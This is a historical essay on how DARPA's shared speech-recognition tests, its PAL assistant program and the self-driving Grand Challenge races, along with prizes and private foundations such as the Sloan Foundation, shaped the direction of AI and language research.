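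Two strings of words can usually be lined up in several ways, and the program picks the one with the lowest total penalty. This undercounts the errors of bad systems, because some wrong words will match by chance. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, reports a simulation by Melvyn Hunt of Canada's National Research Council. For a recognizer that got 96 percent of words right, the measured rates of insertion and deletion were each within a tenth of a percentage point of the true rates. For one that got only 19 percent right, the software reported almost no deletions when the true rate was 26.9 percent. That recognizer's total error rate, counting all three kinds of error, was about 181 percent, but the software measured about 154 percent. The score was therefore trustworthy for comparing good systems, which was what DARPA mostly needed.

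It was also stricter than the target of the 1970s program, which had counted only errors of meaning. Dropping the word "the" accounted for a large share of a good system's mistakes and usually didn't change the meaning, but each omission now counted as a full error. So did transcribing "maximum" as "max". The scoring software could identify such harmless errors, but teams could report them only as a supplement.

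The teams also had to agree on what counted as a word. At first, BBN's system printed "San Diego" as two words, but the standard vocabulary treated it as one. Carnegie Mellon's system sometimes printed "citrus-1", apparently its label for one pronunciation of "citrus". NBS settled on one spelling for every word and combined the best features of the contractors' scoring programs into a standard program.

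A harder problem, which had spoiled the comparison in 1976, was that each team chose how many words could come next. Researchers measure this as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the recognizer has to choose among at each point. BBN found that its error rate typically rose with the square root of perplexity, so a grammar that allowed four times as many choices would double the errors. From June 1988 every team had to run its system twice, once with no grammar and once with a standard grammar with a perplexity of about 60.

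#### Disclosure

Teams presented their methods and scores at regular meetings. Pierce had complained that speech research did not yield "simple, clear, sure knowledge", and Koch and Peterson see the duty to share methods as an answer to him. BBN's final report gives an example of such sharing. Its researchers had expected a recognizer to do better if its dictionary listed several pronunciations of each word. They found instead that one per word was best, because their statistical models already captured the variation. Other DARPA contractors were using ten or more. When Carnegie Mellon, BBN's main competitor, removed the alternatives from its system at BBN's suggestion, its results "improved dramatically", according to BBN.

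A common score also makes relabeling difficult, since no team can lower its error rate by describing old work in new words. A team can still test an old method, as BBN did with a system that grew out of recognition methods it had developed under earlier DARPA contracts.

### Rules against statistics, 1987–88

Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed shared tests in 1985, when he had little money for speech research. Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organized the first one in 1987.

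Koch and Peterson, who interviewed people involved, describe a contest between two systems. Carnegie Mellon's used hand-written rules about speech sounds, and BBN's used hidden Markov models, the statistical method that James Baker had tried in the 1970s. In this account, the statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical system won decisively. Koch and Peterson add that the winner got the grant.

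Pallett's test documents from the time confirm that BBN and Carnegie Mellon were the only entrants in March 1987 and show that their systems did not compete on equal terms.

| Test | Who reported results | Sentences for systems trained on the speaker's voice | Sentences for systems that had to recognize strangers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | BBN, then Carnegie Mellon about a month later | 100 from 4 speakers | 100 different ones from 10 speakers | Each site's own software |
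| October 1987 | BBN and Carnegie Mellon; MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in spring 1988 | 200 from 8 speakers | 160 from 10 speakers, 100 of them shared with the other group | Standard software |
| June 1988 | NBS sent the material to "several sites" | 300 from 12 speakers | The same 300 | Standard software, revised |

BBN's system had trained on the voices it would be tested on, with up to 600 recorded sentences from each speaker. Carnegie Mellon's system, Angel, had the much harder task of recognizing speakers who were not in its training data. The two systems also used different test sentences and scoring programs, and each team chose its own grammar. A narrow lead for BBN therefore could not show that statistical methods were better than rules, and might even have been evidence for Angel. The October test was only somewhat fairer. Of BBN's 200 sentences, 40 were ones on which its system had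 made errors in March. NBS included them to show progress, but nobody completed the analysis.

The June 1988 test was the only one of these early tests to use the same material for speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*. The speaker-dependent systems still had an advantage because they had been trained on the test speakers' voices. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports that BBN's system, trained on 28 minutes of speech from each test speaker, had an error rate of 1.4 percent with its easiest grammar.

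A fairer contest took place inside Carnegie Mellon. Kai-Fu Lee, a graduate student, built a system called Sphinx that used hidden Markov models and, like Angel, had to recognize speech from people it had not been trained on. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, he trained it on 105 speakers and tested it on 150 sentences pooled from the two 1987 tests. The pooling makes his scores hard to compare with those of other laboratories, but his own university was convinced, and by October 1989 Sphinx was its official entry.

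Lee finished his dissertation in April 1988, 13 months after the first test, so he had probably begun it before anyone knew the result. The contests gave Carnegie Mellon a reason to drop its rule-based system and a common measure to justify the decision, but not the idea for the replacement.

The first contests compared teams that DARPA was already paying. BBN's contract ran from April 1985 to July 1989, throughout the tests, and Carnegie Mellon kept taking part after 1987. This doesn't fit the claim about the grant either, though DARPA may well have used the scores when it decided on later funding.

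### From speech to text

DARPA extended the method to language understanding. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, with DARPA's support, set up the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC). Each team's program read news reports or military messages and filled in a form with details of the events they described, such as who had done what and where. Scorers compared the forms with ones people had filled in. After an exploratory meeting in 1987, conferences took place in 1989, 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1995. Only those who had taken the test could attend.

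The Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task combined speech recognition with language understanding. People asked a computer about flights and fares aloud, and the system had to find the answer in a database. DARPA tested ATIS systems every year from 1990 to 1994. From 1989 to 1994 it also held workshops that it strongly encouraged grantees to attend, because it wanted researchers on speech and on written language to work together. The two groups had separate conferences, and speech researchers had mostly trained in engineering, while those working on written language had mostly trained in linguistics and AI.

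### Did researchers move?

Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, tried to find out from the published record. They used the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, which holds papers from its own meetings and related ones. The archive gave them about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors, and they dropped the few from before 1980. They wrote the study for a workshop on the field's history that the ACL held in 2012 for its fiftieth anniversary.

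They began with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. Jurafsky and another senior researcher, Christopher Manning, named the 100 groups it produced and threw out 27 that had no subject, such as lists of pronouns. A paper counted toward each of the remaining 73 topics that made up at least a tenth of it, and its authors counted as working on those topics in the year it appeared.

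For each year, they then counted how many people had published in each pair of topics, and compared every year's pattern with every other year's. The years fell into four periods:

- 1980–1988, when researchers worked on grammar formalisms, language understanding, dialog and dictionaries.
- 1989–1994, the years of MUC, ATIS and the DARPA workshops.
- 1995–2001, when no year closely resembled any other.
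- 2002–2008, when the field settled on topics such as statistical translation, information extraction and the detection of opinions in text.

The program did not know about DARPA's tests, but one of its periods lined up almost exactly with them.

Researchers' movements between topics are more informative. Anderson and colleagues divided the record into three-year windows and counted the people who published on one topic in one window and on another in the next. In the 1980s, people mostly moved among linguistic topics. Around 1990, many moved to government-sponsored topics. Some of them later moved to probabilistic methods, where the early papers were largely about how to measure performance and run experiments. Others moved to named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text. Its first researchers were veterans of MUC, and they were doing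 new work rather than relabeling old work. Research on the task continued after the conferences ended.

#### Who stayed

Anderson and colleagues measured retention as the share of authors publishing in either of two successive three-year windows who published in both. If 100 people published in each window and 50 of them published in both, retention was 50 out of 150, or 33 percent. They counted only authors with at least ten papers, though the trend was similar without the limit. Retention was low in the 1980s, jumped during the government tests, fell when they ended, and then settled above its 1980s level. It rose again after 2001 and was highest at the end of the record.

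Anderson and colleagues also looked at the 50 most-published people among those who first appeared in the archive in 1989. Of these, 25 were speech researchers. After the tests ended, 16 of the 25 never published in the society's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech toward written language. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a "large percentage" remained, but it was 36 percent. A funder who had checked in 1994 would have seen almost three times as many recruits as had stayed by the end of the decade.

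Thirty-six percent is still a good rate for people whose main subject was something else, but the counts of arrivals and departures depend partly on which meetings the archive covers. It includes the proceedings of DARPA's own workshops. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990), for example, is a report of test scores. A speech engineer could therefore become an author in computational linguistics just by reporting to a funder at a workshop. Some of the arrivals of 1989 probably reflect that change in where people published, and most of the 16 who left could have gone on working on speech and published at speech conferences. Retention would therefore rise and fall with the workshops even if nobody changed subject.

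The people who changed subject are stronger evidence that the tests steered research, because the nine who stayed had to take up new work, as did the MUC veterans who went into named entity recognition. But nine is a small number, and the study has no comparison group, so nobody can say how many speech researchers would have moved into language without the tests. Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher retention after 1994, and either would count as a lasting effect. The newcomers may have stayed, or the tests may have left the field with more topics and methods to work on.

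### Entrants without grants

By late 1993 the speech tests included "volunteers" from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom who had no ARPA contract, as Pallett and colleagues reported, so a count of grantees would miss some participants. Liberman (2018), a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who had earlier headed linguistics research at Bell Laboratories, discusses a less recognized effect of such tests in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. He thinks common tasks with shared data and frequent scoring built large research communities that crossed organizational and national boundaries.

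Unfunded entrants, such as laboratories in Paris and Cambridge, got recordings they could not have afforded to make and a score that compared their systems with the best in the world. Adding an entrant cost DARPA very little, since the data and the scoring program already existed. The tests let DARPA influence researchers it had never paid, whereas an ordinary grant mostly influences the people who receive it, and that influence tends to weaken when the money stops.

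Shared testing also continued without DARPA's money. NBS and its successor, NIST, ran seven rounds of tests on the first Resource Management collection between 1987 and 1992. Anyone could then obtain the recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor at the University of Pennsylvania founded in 1992 with help from DARPA money. Researchers at Bell Laboratories turned a set of handwritten digits from NIST into MNIST, one of the best-known test sets in machine learning. Conferences began holding contests with company sponsors and no government role. Church wrote in 2017 that Wayne had arguably been so successful that the program no longer needed him.

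### Would it have happened anyway?

IBM had been building speech recognizers with statistical methods since the 1970s, so the methods did not originate with DARPA's tests. By 1989, according to BBN's report, IBM was estimating which words follow which from about 250 million words of text. A DARPA contractor with a new application might have 1,000 sentences. John Makhoul of BBN, who helped build the hidden Markov models for the 1987–88 tests, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided the method as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson attribute this low opinion largely to a lack of the computing power and data needed to train such large models. Both were increasing quickly.

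Statistics was also entering the study of written text by other routes. Kenneth Church, then at Bell Laboratories, published a statistical program for labeling parts of speech in 1988, before the second MUC conference and ATIS. It became a classic, and other researchers took up the same problem. In Anderson and colleagues' results, such early probabilistic work forms a cluster separate from the government's topics. Benchmarks were spreading elsewhere too. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates them from the late 1950s and says that they "sprung to popularity in the late 1980s", when pattern recognition was turning into machine learning. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) treat the turn to statistics as one of several swings of fashion between logic and probability. On that view, the field was due for a change whether or not DARPA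 acted.

So speech recognition would very likely have become statistical anyway. But DARPA was responsible for some of the growth in data and computing power that supposedly explains the shift. Computers got faster for reasons unrelated to speech research, but DARPA had often paid for the recordings and transcripts that academic groups used. IBM had its own data and little reason to share them. A university group without a large sponsor could not have caught up just by waiting for cheaper computers.

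Shared tests may also have helped to secure funding. Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Wayne restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, and that no other sort of program could have been funded then, "at least in America". BBN's contract counts somewhat against this, because it began more than seven months before the earliest planning draft Pallett cites for the tests, dated December 1985. Church also admired Wayne and belonged to the movement whose success he describes. Still, measurable results protected speech recognition when DARPA cut its spending on AI after 1987. Liberman and Wayne himself, in an article that Interactive AI Magazine summarizes, give the credit to a combination of ambitious numerical targets, strong multiyear funding, the common task method, larger collections of data and faster computers.

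The tests most clearly affected how researchers worked and who worked with whom. Without them, IBM and Bell Laboratories would probably still have shown that statistical methods worked, but each on its own data, so outsiders would have struggled to tell whose system was better. Testing everyone on the same data might have spread from machine learning some years later. The practice reached speech and language research when it did, and included groups from several countries, because DARPA paid for the data and made attendance depend on taking the test.

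### What one number left out

Koch and Peterson accept that the tests transformed AI but think they also did the field serious harm. Scientists usually judge one another's work by many criteria, such as whether it is accurate, simple, cheap, explainable and consistent with theory, and opinion forms slowly. A shared test replaces most of these criteria with accuracy on a task that the funder chose. Koch and Peterson argue that in the long run this produced an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues one approach and neglects the others. When a paper's worth depends on beating the best score, the safest plan for a young researcher is to slightly improve the method that currently holds it.

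The early tests already show some narrowing. In 1987 they included "live talkers", three people who visited BBN and Carnegie Mellon to speak to the systems in person. In March each visitor had 30 sentences to read, but the systems processed only three to five of them interactively in half an hour. The visits took a great deal of work, and NBS dropped them in June 1988. After that, no part of the tests had a person speak and wait for an answer. The change had little effect on how well the tests measured accuracy, since error rates for the visitors had been similar to those for the recordings. But it removed one reason for teams to care how long a user had to wait, although they still had to report processing times.

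Koch and Peterson's own evidence, though, only weakly supports the charge of monoculture for the period up to 2001. They counted about 90,000 papers on five approaches to AI in 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, and found that several methods became popular in turn through the 1990s and 2000s. Reviewers still asked for theory as well as scores. Machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. The field narrowed after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Papers on neural networks then multiplied, while work on the other methods did not grow.

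By then the tests had been running for 25 years, so they can't explain the change by themselves. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, describes a "symbiosis" between the tests and large neural networks. The tests rewarded accuracy, which such networks were uniquely good at, and because nobody could easily see how the networks worked, there was less besides the score to judge them on. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) have also raised the complaint within the society whose archive Anderson and colleagues studied. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, they object to computational linguists' growing obsession with result tables, which they consider irrelevant to knowledge, bad for the environment and a cause of inequality.

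Defenders of the tests can point to the decades before them, when AI's leading figures were in disputes that no evidence could end. John McCarthy, who wanted machines to reason by formal logic, said of the rival camps that "we tend to have these separate empires". Marvin Minsky said of McCarthy's program that it would be nice if he won, "but he can't". Each could show his approach working on small problems chosen to suit it, and they didn't have to compete on the same problems. McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in a 1984 address as president of the AI researchers' association. One of Liberman's colleagues complained that the new tests were "like being in first grade again", but within a few years the tests had settled which kind of system transcribed speech more accurately, a question researchers had argued over since the early 1970s.

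Word error rate measures only how accurately a system transcribes speech. It does not show whether a recognizer with no theory of language explains anything about how people understand speech, which was a large part of what concerned the linguists who had called hidden Markov models "dumb engineering".

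## DARPA's learning assistant and robot vehicle races, 2002–2007

Shared tests mostly scored one skill at a time, such as turning speech into text. In the early 2000s DARPA went back to paying for complete systems, as it had during Strategic Computing, and it did so in two ways. It hired large teams to build a software assistant for office workers and military commanders, and tested their progress every year. For self-driving vehicles, it laid out a race course, offered a cash prize and left the teams to find their own money. The two efforts are worth comparing because the same agency ran them in the same years, although the tasks were very different and the last race came with contracts as well as prizes.

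### A grantee who steered the funder

Some of the methods behind the assistant reached DARPA through Daphne Koller, who had persuaded Dave Gunning to fund her probabilistic models although they were an outlier in his program, High Performance Knowledge Bases. The models handled uncertain information about the links between people, places and organizations well. DARPA then adopted them in the call for proposals for Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), a program it created in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to uncover terrorist networks by combining many sources of information.

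An ordinary probabilistic model is poorly suited to that task because it describes a fixed list of facts about one thing at a time, such as a person's age, job and nationality, and cannot represent that person's connections to others. Koller and her students developed probabilistic relational models, which attach probabilities to the structure of a database. Such a model might include a tendency for two people to know each other if they have worked for the same organization. The computer learns the strength of that tendency from all the pairs in the database and applies it to any new pair. It can then estimate how likely two people are to know each other when the database has no record of a connection, which is what someone searching for a hidden network needs.

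Koller's account, in which the method came before EELD, fits the dates better than that of Alspector and Dietterich, who credit the program with launching this line of research. The paper they cite for the models, by Koller, Lise Getoor, Avi Pfeffer and Nir Friedman, appeared in 2001, a year before the program began.

The money still mattered. Koller writes that the two programs were central to supporting Getoor, Pfeffer and a third student, Ben Taskar, and that the work led to a research community, statistical relational learning, which was still holding regular workshops in 2020. So newcomers entered the field, and the change outlasted the grants. EELD probably also spread the approach, since a call that describes a method gives other applicants a reason to adopt it, though Koller does not say how many did.

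### The assistant

In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced contracts with Carnegie Mellon and SRI International to build a "Perceptive Assistant that Learns" (PAL). The agency later changed "Perceptive" to "Personalized" and kept the initials. According to *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, DARPA wanted computers that could reason, learn from experience, explain what they were doing and "respond robustly to surprise". No computer system of the time could do all of this, so PAL fully qualifies as a capability-gap program.

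Carnegie Mellon's system was called RADAR, and SRI later took over leading it. SRI's own system was CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the effort at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Gunning, who managed PAL for several years, told AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that about half the money went to some 20 universities and research centers. Most of the rest paid for making separate programs work as one system.

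CALO sorted email and documents by project, scheduled meetings, helped prepare presentations, transcribed meetings, and noted who had agreed to do what. Each year DARPA measured how much the whole system's performance improved after a week of learning, and used the results to decide whether to continue. The tests took a lot of work and sometimes interfered with the research, but a team could not pass them with a good component that the rest of the system did not use.

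#### Joining programs that learn separately

Integrating CALO's parts was a research problem as well as an engineering one. For example, one program guessed which project an email belonged to, and another did the same for documents. They had to be separate because an email has a list of recipients, which is a strong clue, and a document usually does not. But the two tasks were so similar that each program should have been able to learn from the other.

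The researchers used attachments to connect the email and document programs. If a user marks an email as belonging to Project K, the attached files probably belong to Project K too, so they become training examples for the document program. The document program may then reclassify a file attached to a different email. That gives the email program a new, less certain example, and the process can repeat. Dietterich, who had worked on the problem himself, and Alspector call this a step toward systems whose separately built parts all learn together.

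#### What came out of it

The best-known result is Siri. Adam Cheyer, the chief architect of SRI's team, used CALO every day and built lighter versions of it, including a toolkit for connecting AI components. As DARPA's support wound down, SRI put its own money into a phone assistant based on the toolkit. It spun out a company in 2007, Apple bought the company in 2010, and Siri came with the iPhone 4S in 2011. The founders had meant to let businesses and users teach Siri new procedures, the kind of learning that had been the point of the program, but the version Apple released could not learn this way. The Army got more of that ability. CALO's programs for learning tasks went into its command software, Command Post of the Future, so that staff could teach it routine jobs such as preparing the morning briefing.

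The effect on academic research is harder to find. PAL's university groups worked on probabilistic relational models, conditional random fields (a way of labeling whole sequences, such as the words of a sentence) and related methods that combine probability with structure. Conditional random fields date from 2001, two years before the contracts, and Koller's probabilistic relational models are as old. PAL paid for much of this research and must have sped some of it up, but researchers were already moving toward these topics before the funding began.

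If PAL steered academics, it should have been toward integration, which few of them would otherwise have worked on. In 2020 Alspector and Dietterich recommended that the government set a new integration challenge every ten years, and said that DARPA was the only US agency that could fund one. Their recommendation suggests that PAL did not leave behind a community that kept integrating systems on its own. This conclusion is provisional because nobody appears to have compared what PAL's researchers published before, during and after the program. Still, PAL's clearest products were a company and a military tool.

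### The desert races

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 and had allowed the Defense Department to award cash prizes. DARPA used that authority to pursue the goal. Its first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

DARPA (2006) set out the rules of the second race in a report to Congress. Vehicles had to drive with nobody on board and no remote control. Team leaders had to be US citizens, and teams could not charge expenses to a government contract. Each team had to describe its design in a paper that DARPA published, much as speech researchers had to explain their systems after each test. DARPA revealed the exact route two hours before the start, so teams could not prepare for particular bends and ditches.

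| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prize money | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, four of them in time | 6 |
| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, 7.3 miles | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, averaging 14 mph |

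DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen teams in 2004. The race went badly. One vehicle hit a fence, another backed up when it encountered sagebrush, and Carnegie Mellon's went farthest before taking a hairpin turn too fast. In the second race, nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 starters went farther than Carnegie Mellon's had in 2004, by DARPA's count. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, was so slow that officials stopped it at sunset and let it finish the next morning.

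#### What Stanford did differently

A Stanford team led by the roboticist Sebastian Thrun built the winning car, Stanley. The team treated the race as a software competition. It started with an ordinary Volkswagen Touareg, which could already handle the terrain, and added five laser range finders, a camera and radar. Software combined their readings into a map of drivable ground and used it to set the car's direction and speed.

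Stanley learned from examples which ground was safe to drive on, a task for which an engineer might have written rules. Before the race, a person drove the car over rough tracks, and the program used the ground under the wheels as examples of safe terrain to set its thresholds for what counted as an obstacle. It kept learning during the race. The lasers measured the shape of the ground close ahead, and the program used the smooth patches as examples of what the road looked like to the camera. It could then recognize similar ground in the camera images beyond the lasers' range, which let the car drive faster. The program updated its examples as the light or the surface changed.

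Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) say in *Stanley* that the software relied mainly on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. The robot's victory is weaker evidence for those methods than it seems. Stanley beat the faster of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles by 11 minutes in almost seven hours. Carnegie Mellon had worked on hardware, including a stabilized mount that protected its laser from vibration. A team from a Louisiana insurance company came fourth, about 40 minutes behind Stanley. Testing might account for the 11-minute margin, since Stanford had a complete prototype in the desert ten months before the race, drove it for hundreds of miles, and had a separate group do the testing.

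#### The research that came before

The jump from 7 miles to 132 in the year and a half between the two races built on decades of earlier research. DARPA had funded mobile robots since the 1960s, and in 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, part of its Strategic Computing program, crossed open country using its own sensors. It moved at about 3 miles an hour and completed about three-quarters of its test runs. Carnegie Mellon, one of the subcontractors, continued with its own series of vehicles. In 1995 one of them steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. The same year, a car from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark.

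The later winners came out of this older research. Carnegie Mellon had the best vehicle in 2004, took second and third place in 2005, and won in 2007. Thrun had worked there before he moved to Stanford. The prize therefore drew on existing expertise, but it changed the standard. A vehicle now had to cover the whole distance at speed, on a route its builders had not seen, with nobody ready to take the wheel. Research grants had rarely demanded that, and by the second race several teams could do it.

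The races also drew in people who would probably never have applied for a DARPA contract, including the insurance company's team. Of the 195 applicants in 2005, 160 had not entered the year before. DARPA told Congress in a report that students were mentioning the race in their graduate school applications and that its managers were getting proposals from people new to the agency. Congress would decide whether DARPA could keep awarding prizes, so the agency had a strong reason to include such stories. The application counts are reliable, but they do not show how many applicants were still working on vehicles a few years later.

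### City streets, 2007

DARPA held the Urban Challenge on the streets of a closed Air Force base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to follow California traffic law as they merged, parked, passed and took their turn at four-way stops among 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA gave each team its list of checkpoints five minutes before the start, and the judges counted traffic violations as well as time. Electronic Design reported that Boss, Carnegie Mellon's Chevrolet Tahoe, finished about 20 minutes ahead of Stanford's car. Virginia Tech came third.

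The 2007 race was no longer a pure prize contest, because DARPA also offered development contracts of up to $1 million. Virginia Tech (2006) reported that it was one of 11 teams chosen from 65. These teams had to reach technical milestones to collect the money, and the government got limited rights to their technology. Other teams could enter without support. Five of the six vehicles that finished came from teams with contracts, and the sixth was the University of Pennsylvania's. DARPA had presumably picked the strongest teams, so their success does not show that the contracts made the difference, but the 2007 result also cannot count as evidence that prizes work alone.

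Congress inadvertently tested how much the cash mattered when it let DARPA's authority to award prizes lapse in 2006. The agency said the winners would get trophies instead. PAVE, a Princeton team without a contract, wondered in *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* how many teams would still enter. In the end 89 teams applied. The deadline for those without contracts fell while DARPA could offer only trophies, so dozens of teams were willing to build a self-driving car without a promise of cash. The cash was back by August 2007, as *DARPA announces semi-finalists in robot challenge* (2007) reported. Fewer than half as many teams applied as in 2005, but the task was much harder, so the loss of the money may explain little of the drop.

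### From the races to Google

Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, watched the 2005 race and a few years later persuaded Thrun to start the company's self-driving car project, which is now Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team had taken part in the races. Chris Urmson had been director of technology for Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, and Michael Montemerlo had led the work on Stanley's software. Anthony Levandowski had built a self-balancing motorcycle at Berkeley that failed to qualify for the 2005 race.

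Other participants went elsewhere in the industry. Urmson later cofounded Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, and Bryan Salesky, who had led software development for Boss, cofounded Argo AI, which Ford backed. Dave Hall, an inventor who entered the desert races with his own team, built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that scanned all around a vehicle. His company, Velodyne, sold it to other teams, and most of the finishers in 2007 carried one, as did Google's early cars.

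Thrun has said that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. He won the race and then ran Google's self-driving car project, so he is not a neutral judge, and carmakers might have developed the technology on their own. But the record shows that Google hired people from the races. Google learned from the races that the technology could work and whom to hire, and the races gathered those people in one place. They also kept a group of roboticists working on self-driving vehicles for the rest of their careers, after the prize money had run out. The races therefore steered the field, though they moved much of the work from universities to companies. The armed forces came nowhere near their goal of making a third of their ground vehicles unmanned by 2015.

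When DARPA (2014) announced a contest in automated computer security, it expected the contest to bring new research and commercial investment, as the first Grand Challenge had.

### What studies of prizes have measured

Economists are more cautious. The review *Innovation inducement prizes* says the basic problem is estimating what would have happened without the prize. Famous examples do not help much, because people remember the prizes that worked. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, calls several of the best-known cases potentially misleading, including Britain's eighteenth-century prize for finding longitude at sea. Drawing on samples of inventors and prizes from Britain, France and the United States, she concludes that such rewards had several disadvantages in design and practice. Even Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, says that systematic evidence of whether they cause innovation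 "is still emerging", partly because prizes differ so much.

#### Prizes for a future feat

The closest study of a working prize is *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), by Murray, Stern and colleagues. They followed the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline and be manufactured commercially. They interviewed teams, organizers and sponsors, attended the main events, and surveyed participants several times.

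MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. The teams included start-ups, families, racing enthusiasts and high schools, and most of the money was private. Together they spent far more than the purse, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many said winning was not a major motive and mentioned publicity, new markets or fun. The organizers had to change the rules during the contest, splitting it into two divisions and adding two races. Murray also stresses that prizes are expensive to run, which sponsors tend to forget. For example, DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 Grand Challenge in addition to the $2 million prize.

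Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, found the same pattern of spending in the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, whose winner had spent about $30 million. This looks like a bargain for the sponsor, but it also means that a purse attracts only teams that can pay most of the cost themselves or find someone who will. Kay also notes that the races were only a small share of DARPA's research on autonomous vehicles, so even the progress between 2004 and 2007 had other sources.

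These studies explain who enters a prize competition and why. They cannot show whether the technology would have arrived without the prize, because neither compares a field that had a prize with a similar field that had none.

#### Prizes for past work

A much larger study does have a comparison group, but it concerns a different kind of prize. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 awards for past work, such as the Turing Award in computer science. Committees gave these awards about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, 11,539 topics in all. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the award on six measures, including papers, citations and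 new authors.

Jin and colleagues found that ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were producing about 40 percent more papers than the matched ones (a difference of 0.335 in natural logarithms). They also had 37 percent more new entrants, almost half of whom were publishing for the first time, and 55 percent more continuing authors. Topics grew more when the honored work was recent, while prize money made only a small difference. To check whether extra grants explained the growth, the researchers looked at 2,853 topics with grants from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, and found that funding had stayed flat.

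These effects are large, about the size a funder hopes for when it tries to build a field. Jin and colleagues are careful, with good reason, not to call them causal. Prize committees are experts who try to honor work that matters. If they can tell which topics are about to take off, prizewinning topics would outgrow topics with the same past record even if the prizes had no effect. The stronger growth after awards for recent work fits that explanation as well as it fits the idea that prizes attract people. The link between awards and topics is also loose, because a winner's ten papers on a subject may have nothing to do with the prize. About 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

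Murray and Kay's work is more relevant evidence for funders who want to offer a prize for something nobody has done, as DARPA did and the ARC Prize later did with reasoning puzzles. The growth that Jin and colleagues measured follows awards for past work, when young scientists can see that the topic leads somewhere. The Grand Challenge may have had some of this effect after October 2005, because a public win had shown that the task was possible. To find out, someone would have to compare research on self-driving vehicles after the race with research on similar robotics topics that had no race.

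## Private foundations, institutes and prizes, 1976–2026

DARPA has to satisfy Congress and the armed forces, and its program managers leave after a few years. A private donor usually has less money but can pick a topic the government has no use for and stay with it. Four such efforts tried to change how researchers study intelligence in people or machines. The Sloan Foundation paid universities to bring several disciplines together. A Canadian institute helped a small group of neural-network researchers keep meeting. Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen set up a laboratory. An AI researcher and an entrepreneur offered a prize.

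### The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science

In 1976 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had just finished a successful program to support the new field of neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents next wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind, which they named "cognitive science". George Miller, a psychologist who helped plan the new program, tells the story in *The cognitive revolution* (2003). Researchers at Harvard were already doing this work under the name cognitive studies, those at Carnegie Mellon called it information-processing psychology, and those at the University of California, San Diego, called it cognitive science. Miller writes that the name didn't really matter until Sloan took an interest.

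Miller also influenced what Sloan funded. A member of its staff had talked to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending an investment in AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would be spent on computers, and that AI was only part of a larger movement that included psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. Sloan was then sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it liked the idea of a broader group of grantees.

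A committee from these fields met once, in Kansas City, to report on the state of cognitive science in 1978. Its members knew their own fields and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours, experts in one field were no longer willing to judge another, so each member summarized his or her own field, and Miller and two other editors patched the summaries together. The report's diagram shows the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with lines joining eleven of the fifteen possible pairs, those that already had a joint area of research, such as psycholinguistics.

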